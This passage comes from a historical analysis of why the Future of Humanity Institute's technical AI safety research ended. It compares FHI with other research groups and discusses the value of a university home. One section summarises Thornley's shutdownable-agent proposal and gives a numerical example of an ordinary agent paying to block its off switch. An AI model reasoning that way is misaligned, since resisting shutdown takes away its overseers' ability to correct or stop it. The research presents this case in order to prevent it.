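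The two institutes, both in the same Faculty, also differed in fundraising. At the end of 2021, FHI still expected to regain permission to raise money in the new year. In August 2022, Open Philanthropy awarded the Global Priorities Institute £2,005,206 over two years, as Good Ventures' *Global Priorities Institute* (2022) records. Good Ventures' *Global Priorities Institute* (2023) lists two more grants from October 2023, together worth £2,395,000, which went through Oxford and the charity Effective Ventures. Oxford was therefore handling new money for the Global Priorities Institute at about the time the Faculty decided not to renew the last contracts at FHI.

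The Faculty of Philosophy also took on a new institute during the freeze, the Institute for Ethics in AI, which it says launched in February 2021 following a donation from the financier Stephen Schwarzman. The Global Priorities Institute was adding researchers, though it should have struggled too if the Faculty was short of administrative capacity. This weakens the case a sceptic could make for Oxford's own explanation, that setting up the new institute may have used capacity the Future of Humanity Institute needed.

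Ough's description of the Global Priorities Institute as "less zany than FHI and more academically legible" helps explain why the Faculty got on better with it. The list of work that the institute published on closing supports this description. Its staff wrote for journals such as *Ethics*, *Noûs* and *Philosophical Studies*, and its junior economists went on to places like Stanford, Chicago and MIT, achievements that philosophy and economics departments recognise. The institute also changed its leader, whereas FHI had the same director for 19 years. Hilary Greaves, the founding director, handed over in 2022 to Eva Vivalt, who took leave from her post at Toronto, as she explained in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*.

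The institute even did research that would have counted as technical at FHI. Elliott Thornley, one of its philosophers, worked on how to design an agent that lets people switch it off, a problem Armstrong had taken up in 2010. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposed training agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. He proved that, under some further conditions, such an agent ignores how likely each running time is.

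Suppose an agent earns 10 if it runs for one day and 20 if it runs for two, and there is a 90% chance that people will switch it off after the first day. Blocking the switch costs 1 and cuts that chance to 10%. An ordinary agent expects 11 if it leaves the switch alone and 18 if it blocks it, so it blocks the switch. An agent of Thornley's kind might give the two running times equal weight, whatever their probabilities. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 15 and blocking it is worth 14, so the agent has no reason to interfere.

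Thornley had already published on the problem in *Philosophical Studies* in 2024, and he wrote a related paper with four co-authors for a technical AI safety conference in 2025. The Faculty could evidently host safety research when a philosopher did it and a philosophy journal would publish it. This is some evidence that Armstrong's theoretical work could have continued there in a less troubled institute, but not that Evans's experiments could have.

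The Global Priorities Institute closed at the end of July 2025, eight months after Ough had cited it as a body that survived the Faculty's bureaucracy. It has given no reason. Vivalt had resigned for personal reasons, Adam Bales had become acting director, and funding had become harder to get, but nobody involved has said that any of this caused the closure. The institute had better relations with the Faculty than FHI did, a more conventional record and no known hiring freeze, yet it lasted only seven years, so FHI might not still exist even if it had avoided the freeze.

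### Berkeley, Cambridge and MIRI

The Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, is a better match for FHI's technical side. The computer scientist Stuart Russell founded it in 2016, and its researchers worked on some of the same subjects as FHI's, including how machines can learn what people want. Researchers left throughout the period. Rohin Shah went to DeepMind after his doctorate, Adam Gleave co-founded the non-profit FAR AI, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell became a professor at MIT. These examples are not a full count, so they can't be used to compare the center's rate of departures with FHI's.

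The centre was designed to handle departures, however, because doctoral students graduate and a computer science department admits new ones every year. It was led by a permanent professor and had about $11 million in cash and pledges at the end of 2021, enough for roughly six years at its planned 2022 rate of spending. FHI's doctoral scholarships gave it a little of the same resilience, but it had no similar supply of replacements for its contract researchers.

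Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk has more in common with FHI as a whole. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had once handled FHI's relations with the Faculty, returned to lead the Cambridge centre in 2021. Around the same time, Jess Whittlestone, who worked on AI policy, left for a think tank, and the centre hired two people. Departures and arrivals can roughly balance like this in an ordinary year at a university institute. But the Cambridge centre did little technical AI safety research, so its staff changes don't show whether universities were losing technical people in particular.

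MIRI, the Berkeley non-profit that had worked with Armstrong on corrigibility, shrank sharply in the same months that FHI's hiring freeze began, but it did so because its research hadn't worked. In December 2020 it announced that the programme it had begun in 2017 had produced disappointing results, and most of its engineers left as it wound the programme down. It had about $30 million in reserve, and no university or other body was stopping it from hiring.

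Companies did attract many AI researchers. In 2021 about 65% of new AI PhDs in North America took jobs in industry, up from about 41% ten years earlier, according to the Computing Research Association's survey of universities. FHI recruited partly from this group, at Oxford salaries. Because the figures cover only new graduates' first jobs, they are a poor guide to whether someone like Armstrong, with ten years at the institute, would leave. They are more useful for judging how hard it would have been to replace him. More than a quarter of the 2021 graduates still chose academia, and FHI needed only one or two of them.

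### The Alignment Team and Sequent

In 2026 Geoffrey Irving left his post as chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, to start a non-profit called Sequent. Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau came from AISI's Alignment Team, and Sequent said more of the team were joining. The other founders came from Timaeus, a research group that applies singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how systems such as neural networks learn, to AI safety. One of them, Daniel Murfet, had already given up a tenured university post in pure mathematics to do this work.

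The founders' main reason was scale. Sequent is meant to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, and the founders want to raise $100 million to $150 million initially, roughly six to nine times FHI's largest award. They don't think any single approach to alignment is very likely to succeed, so they want to pursue several in one organisation. They argue that if separate organisations swap ideas every six months and superintelligence arrives in a few years, the ideas will go through very few rounds of improvement. A large organisation can also pay once for the security that AI companies may demand before sharing their strongest models, and can afford the computing that automated research needs.

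They also chose not to join a company, because they think that safety research inside the AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches and that outsiders will find it easier to speak out if their own results are bad news. Irving once believed that most of the safety work he wanted to do belonged inside a company, a view he calls "a bad take" in *Reflections on AISI*.

He also left because he was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area for his family. He describes AISI as his favourite job so far and says that friction with the government had in many ways decreased, because good results won people more freedom. Neither account contains complaints like FHI's about Oxford. A technical safety team can evidently lose its most senior people to a non-profit even when its employer is well funded and on good terms with them.

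This comparison has limits. Founders seeking money and staff have little to gain by criticising a former employer, and Irving is staying on as an adviser to AISI. The sums and the urgency are also specific to 2026. When Armstrong left FHI in early 2022, hardly anyone could have hoped to raise $100 million for alignment theory, and nobody had AI systems that could do much of the research, so FHI's researchers had less drawing them away than Irving's team did.

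But when Irving left, he used his account to invite experienced researchers to apply for his old job, something Armstrong could not do when he left.

### How much FHI would have lost anyway

| Group | Subject and size | Leadership | Money | Hiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | AI governance; core team of ten at its relaunch | Garfinkel took over from Dafoe in 2021 | $3.8 million raised in 2021 | Open after it left Oxford |
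| Global Priorities Institute | Philosophy and economics; 15 researchers in late 2021 | New director in 2022 | Open Philanthropy and private donors | Growing during FHI's freeze |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | Machine learning; spent $1.25 million in 2021 | A permanent professor | About $11 million in reserve | New doctoral students |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | Mostly policy and broader risks; size unknown | New director in 2021 | Unknown | Two hires in 2021 |
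| MIRI | Mathematical theory; spent $7.5 million in 2020 | Independent non-profit | About $30 million in reserve | Free to hire, but shrinking by choice |
| AISI's Alignment Team | Technical; size unknown | Irving, until 2026 | Government | Irving's job open to applicants |

Two of these groups belong or once belonged to the same Faculty as FHI, so comparing them with FHI can show what the Faculty's treatment of FHI changed, but neither had a technical team like FHI's. The groups that did technical work had different employers, and AISI's case is from a different period. No single comparison therefore isolates the effect of the freeze, but together they point fairly consistently to the same part of FHI's loss as unusual.

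Departures were normal at other groups. Berkeley, MIRI and AISI all lost technical staff without a hiring freeze, to non-profits and universities as well as company labs. The same general movement could explain why Armstrong and Evans left. It could equally explain the loss of their research lines, since at most of these places a line of research depended on the person doing it.

FHI was unusual in being unable to replace the researchers who left. Its own hiring before the freeze is a better guide than the comparison groups to how many people it would otherwise have appointed. It made one known technical appointment in the 28 months before the freeze, and at that rate it would have made one or two more in the 41 months that remained before the closure. That estimate rests on Hammond alone, and if he was a doctoral scholar, the true rate of staff appointments may have been zero. The estimate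 could also be too low, because two empty posts would have given FHI a stronger reason to recruit than it had in 2019, and the Global Priorities Institute built a staff of 15 through the same Faculty in under four years.

Without the hiring freeze, but with the same boom in AI jobs, FHI would probably have had two or three technical researchers in 2023, not counting the causal incentives group. It actually had only Drexler. The new hires would most likely have been junior and would have brought their own research questions.

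## What the date implies about university homes

How much one or two extra researchers would have mattered depends on what Oxford gave such people that they couldn't have found elsewhere. In *FHI has shut down yesterday*, a discussion thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter asked more generally when keeping a university happy is worth any limits it puts on what an organisation can do. The end date of FHI's technical research can't answer this alone, though each possible date suggests an answer.

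### What each date seems to show

If the research lines ended when Oxford closed FHI in April 2024, that would show they needed the university only if their researchers had tried to continue elsewhere and failed, and there is no known case of that. The work still going in 2023 had other support. Causal incentives, the line that lasted longest, had a leader at DeepMind and two senior authors in Oxford's computer science department, and none of their jobs depended on FHI. People who worked on other subjects carried on after losing FHI. Sandberg, for instance, planned to do more of his research at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, which he describes in *Thoughts at the End of an Era* as academic but not part of a university.

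If the research ended during the freeze, one could draw two opposite conclusions about university homes. One online commenter thought the closure had been inevitable for some time, because no institute can survive if its parent bans it from hiring and raising money. On that view, a home like FHI's was worth very little after 2020. But Armstrong and Evans left during the freeze and continued their research at a company and a non-profit, so one could equally conclude that they had never needed a university.

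The commenter's argument holds for FHI, though partly because FHI's short contracts left it no time to wait for the Faculty to change its mind. The argument is also about a hostile parent institution, and doesn't address how valuable a friendly one is. The Global Priorities Institute was growing in the same Faculty at the time.

The argument based on Armstrong and Evans fails for a different reason. Armstrong left after ten years on an Oxford salary and Evans after at least five, and by then both had co-authors, a reputation and a research programme. Their later work shows that they could do without FHI in 2022, but not that they could have done without it in 2011 or 2015, when hardly anyone else would have paid them to work on these questions.

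If the lines of technical research were already leaving before 2020, their early end may have been a success for FHI, whose policy was to hand on the topics it had grown in what Sandberg calls "the sheltered FHI greenhouse". Leike is probably not a good example of this. Ough notes that after his time at FHI he helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training on people's judgements that every major language model now uses. But he had spent only about six months at FHI, on projects that were already joint with OpenAI and DeepMind, and he would probably have done the same work without it.

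Sandberg wrote about the greenhouse as FHI was closing, when he had a reason to make departures look planned. But the policy was older. In FHI's first progress report, from April 2006, Bostrom called the research agenda "opportunistic" and said that the institute would go where new insights brought the greatest payoff. FHI wound down its work on human enhancement around 2010 because it expected AI and global catastrophes to matter more. It is much less certain that FHI stopped researching human oversight on purpose in 2019, since nobody has described such a decision.

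Even if FHI's role was to start research subjects and pass them on to other institutions, it had to keep hiring people to start new ones. The freeze would therefore have damaged it even if all its earlier lines of research were safe elsewhere.

### The missing comparison

The value of a university home is the difference between what people did there and what they would have done without it. The date when technical safety research at FHI ended is evidence only about what they did.

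Some invented numbers make this clearer. Suppose FHI's technical researchers produced eight good papers during the freeze and would have produced twelve if the Faculty had let them hire. The freeze then prevented four papers. If the same people, with the same funder, would have produced eleven at a non-profit, a university home without a freeze would have added only one paper. If they would have produced five at a non-profit, it would have added seven. FHI's real record, including the date it stopped, would be the same in both cases.

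An "unfrozen FHI" can also mean different things. The estimate of one or two extra researchers assumes that the Faculty went back to how it acted from 2018 to 2020, when FHI could recruit slowly and mostly for junior posts. An FHI that could appoint senior computer scientists and receive a grant in a week would have done far more, but it would have needed a university that worked differently from Oxford.

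Ough thinks that if FHI had never existed, the world would still have invented AI governance and eventually considered whether digital minds might be sentient, but it would have had fewer trained people and been slower to notice the dangers of AI. FHI's technical work also seems to have given the field a head start and trained people. Researchers elsewhere soon took up most of FHI's technical questions, so it's hard to name one that would never have been asked without FHI.

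### Starting, training, continuing and expanding

A university can help researchers start a line of research, train others to work on it, continue it when someone leaves, and expand it with computing power and engineers. Oxford did some of these things well for FHI and others poorly, and the hiring freeze affected them differently.

FHI's Oxford affiliation was most useful at the start. AI practitioners doubted that there was any real science in AI safety, according to Sandberg, and FHI's researchers answered them partly by publishing at ordinary AI conferences. The affiliation must have helped. Ough treats a paper that the self-taught Yudkowsky wrote with Bostrom as the moment when Yudkowsky's ideas entered academia. By 2021 companies and non-profits were paying for the same kind of research, and the affiliation mattered less.

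Part of the protection FHI gave its staff was from Oxford itself, however. In its early years the institute did some less relevant research to pay its bills, and it had to choose people who would make sense to the outside Faculty members on its appointment panels. Bostrom then protected his staff from teaching and most meetings. A member quoted in Sandberg's report thought FHI depended on rare people and an intellectual culture, not on any secret in its structure, and that once those were in place, shielding people from constraints could help. A non-profit with the same people could presumably shield them in the same way.

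People could also sometimes start new projects without a contract. Sandberg and Peter Eckersley, a research associate of FHI, founded the AI Objectives Institute while putting off a paper. It held a joint meeting with FHI in November 2021, a year into the freeze.

Universities have an advantage in training because they can award doctorates, and doctoral students can spend years on one problem. But FHI's scholars' programme gave no degree, so a non-profit could run one like it. FHI created the programme because its job applicants seemed too narrow and too uninterested in connecting their research with other people's. FHI kept few of the people it trained, so much of the benefit went to other employers. This is good for the field but did little to sustain FHI's own lines of research.

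FHI was poorly set up to continue research even before the freeze. Unlike the Berkeley centre, it had no permanent professor or yearly intake of students in technical safety, except through other departments, so a line of research usually depended on one person with a fixed-term contract. The large shared whiteboards in its old offices were an informal substitute. In *Thoughts at the End of an Era*, Sandberg describes them as the institute's working memory. He often learned of new ideas by seeing them there, and a quick calculation could draw in colleagues and sometimes grow into a long collaboration. FHI lost this when it moved to Trajan House, and Ough reports that senior staff came in less often afterwards. Some of this continuity would therefore have been lost in 2021 even if the Faculty had let FHI hire.

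The university was worst at handling expansion. Kulveit told Ough that losing the forecasting grant made him worry about the same delays with other risks FHI studied. Experiments on large language models raise further problems because they need models that companies own and engineers who are hard to attract on Oxford's pay scales, which lifting the freeze would not have changed.

### Two research lines compared

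Causal incentives and truthful language models are a useful pair, because both were active during the freeze and only one stayed in Oxford.

| What the home could do | Causal incentives | Truthful language models |
|---|---|---|
| Start the line | Carey and his DeepMind co-authors began it just before the freeze | Evans began it at FHI during the freeze, with Lin and Hilton |
| Train people | Probably doctoral students, some with supervisors in computer science | Research scholars, until FHI could take no more |
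| Continue the line | Oxford professors and DeepMind kept it going until at least 2023 | Evans took it to California |
| Expand the line | Needed little, as the work was mathematical | Needed engineers and large models, which Evans found outside Oxford |

FHI's part in causal incentives research may have begun well before the first paper. A photograph in Sandberg's report shows Tom Everitt, later the main author in this line of work at DeepMind, working on technical AI safety with Leike and Armstrong in 2016. FHI was a place where such people met, and it employed or funded Carey. After that, the research relied mostly on people the Faculty of Philosophy didn't pay. If the Faculty had closed FHI in 2021 instead of 2024, the group would have lost some desks and perhaps some scholarships, but the two professors and DeepMind would still have been there.

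Evans depended on FHI more. It had paid him for at least five years before TruthfulQA, and Ough describes his two co-authors on that test as FHI research scholars. Once he wanted to train and test many large models, FHI had much less to offer him.

The end dates are a poor guide to how much each line of research depended on its university home. Causal incentives lasted longer at Oxford because it needed so little from the Faculty that it could continue through the freeze. The truthfulness research left early, after FHI had done a good deal to create it.

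The two lines of research would also have gained different things if FHI had been free to hire. Evans could have appointed a junior researcher or two, which might have kept him in Oxford for another year or so, but the engineers and the models would still have been elsewhere. If Carey and Hammond were doctoral students, FHI could have offered them jobs when they finished, and might then have had a small theoretical group of its own in 2024. Permission to hire would therefore have helped the theoretical line more, although that line looks less damaged in the record.

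### Oxford without the Faculty

The Faculty was only one part of Oxford, so its decisions weren't necessarily the whole university's judgment of FHI. In FHI's first decade, the main source of support was the Oxford Martin School, which provided 60% of the funding that Sandberg counts for 2005 to 2016. The School also pushed its institutes to explain how their research could change the world, which suited FHI better than a philosophy department's interest in journal articles.

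Other FHI research had already moved elsewhere in Oxford. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's estimate that 47% of jobs may be at risk from automation came from a Martin School-funded programme at FHI, and a separate Martin School programme on employment continued the work. FHI passed its study of risk models in the insurance industry to a collaboration with Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking. Neither project was about AI safety, but both show that research could leave FHI and stay in the university.

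Researchers could also move within the university, within limits. After the closure Ord went to the Oxford Martin School. The University of Oxford Philosophy Faculty's staff page *Anders Sandberg* lists Sandberg as an Oxford Martin Senior Fellow from 2016, and he also taught students at Reuben College. Yet he lost his Oxford post along with everyone else, so a fellowship in one part of the university evidently didn't replace a contract in another.

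The technical group might have fitted best in computer science or engineering. Its papers went to peer-reviewed AI conferences, which count for a great deal in those departments but little in philosophy. The causal incentives work was in practice already half based there. A commenter in *FHI has shut down yesterday* sympathised with Oxford because research at FHI had come to look like activism, citing a proposal for a national biosecurity institute. Another replied that social scientists publish policy recommendations all the time. Neither complained about the technical papers, and a compromise with a university would probably have harmed that research less than it harmed FHI's policy work.

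FHI's senior staff looked for another home within Oxford. Besides the move to physics, they considered joining a college and discussed having Bostrom direct the research while a chief executive ran the institute. None of these plans was carried out. All of them would have kept the technical researchers together with philosophers and biosecurity experts, whom a science department would have had less reason to want. Moving three or four people to computer science would have been much simpler, but there is no sign that anyone proposed it.

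### Research that nobody started

The record of FHI's research lines has a survivorship bias because it contains only research that somebody did. If the freeze stopped FHI from hiring a person who would have begun a new line in 2022, that line is missing from the record. Comparing the lines that existed therefore makes the freeze look less harmful than it was.

Kulveit's plan for worldwide forecasts is a rare exception, which people know about because he had a team and a willing donor before the university turned the money down. There is no similar account of the candidates who never saw an advertisement, or of the projects researchers didn't plan because FHI couldn't have staffed them.

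Unpublished work has the same effect. In the 2019 brainstorm about threats to FHI, someone warned that too much of the institute's research would end up in private documents and so have little wider influence. Ten colleagues voted for this suggestion, and no suggestion received more than 15 votes. The FHI veteran who told Ough about this added that the brainstorm document seemed to have ended up the same way. Some of FHI's thinking on AI safety may have left no public record, even when the institute was at its largest.

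The nine technical researchers in the staff records produced seven lines of research between them, or about 0.8 each. At that rate, one or two more people would have started roughly one or two more lines. That is probably too high, because Armstrong and Evans account for most of the seven and stayed for many years, whereas someone hired in 2021 would have had about three years before the closure. Most likely, they would have started one new line or none. A single line can still matter a lot, and the estimate leaves out the research scholars whom FHI couldn't admit after 2020. Scholars like those who worked on TruthfulQA were inexpensive and numerous, so their absence may have been the larger loss.

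The survivorship problem also makes life outside the university look better than it is. Armstrong and Evans are easy to find because they founded organisations with websites. A researcher who left FHI, failed to find funding for the same subject and took an unrelated job would be much harder to trace. The next employers of six of the nine are unknown or uncertain.

### Whether FHI should have left

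Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020. This would have had clear advantages for the technical research, since an independent institute could have paid engineers what it liked, accepted Kulveit's grant and replaced people as they left. GovAI did all right after leaving in 2021.

Money would have been a problem, though probably not for long. By the earlier estimates, between £3 million and £5.3 million of the 2018 grant (about $4 million to $7 million) was unspent when the freeze began. If the funder and the university had let FHI take that money, it would have covered a group of GovAI's size for two to almost six years, or all 40 people at FHI for about a year. Open Philanthropy was also still giving FHI millions in 2021 and would presumably have supported it elsewhere.

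Bostrom was speaking in 2024, with hindsight. In 2019 FHI's offices were overflowing and it had a record grant, so leaving Oxford would have looked reckless. He may also have had more reason than his staff to want to break with the university. The final closure relieved him because he had expected the Faculty to let the institute "bleed out", and he told Ough he had had his fill of academia.

His colleagues were reluctant to go. Ough says they valued their association with Oxford, and their holding on to it despite the serious problems it caused them is among the better evidence that a university home was worth something. It is less clear exactly what they valued about it. By 2025 Ord and Fin Moorhouse, a former research scholar, were working at Forethought, a non-profit in Oxford with no formal link to the university. They were still in the city with several of their old colleagues, which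 suggests that at least part of what the staff feared losing didn't depend on Oxford's contracts, though the staff couldn't have known that in 2020.

In his eulogy for FHI, at a pub gathering after the closure, Ord called its death "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. If so, lifting the freeze alone would not have saved it. Ough doesn't report which causes Ord had in mind. The obvious candidates include the freeze, Bostrom's management, the 1996 email and the collapse of Bankman-Fried's business, and they weren't all independent of one another. The freeze and the failed move to physics both involved FHI's bad relationship with the Faculty. A commenter in *FHI has shut down yesterday*, who had been consulted in a review of FHI's options within Oxford, described that relationship as "already highly dysfunctional" before the email came out. Repairing it might therefore have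 removed several causes together, not only the freeze.

Sandberg writes in the final report that FHI "did not live past its time", and in his personal essay that it closed before its time. Both can be true, because an institute that closes early has not outlasted its usefulness. He worries about organisations that lose their purpose and keep consuming resources, and he passes on a friend's suggestion that every organisation should close after 20 years, one year more than FHI lasted, and start again if anyone still needs it.

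Technical AI safety was no longer neglected by 2024, so by Sandberg's own rule FHI should have been handing it on to others. The greater loss may have been whatever FHI would have taken up next. One candidate was its programme on digital minds, which was only a few years old when Oxford closed the institute.
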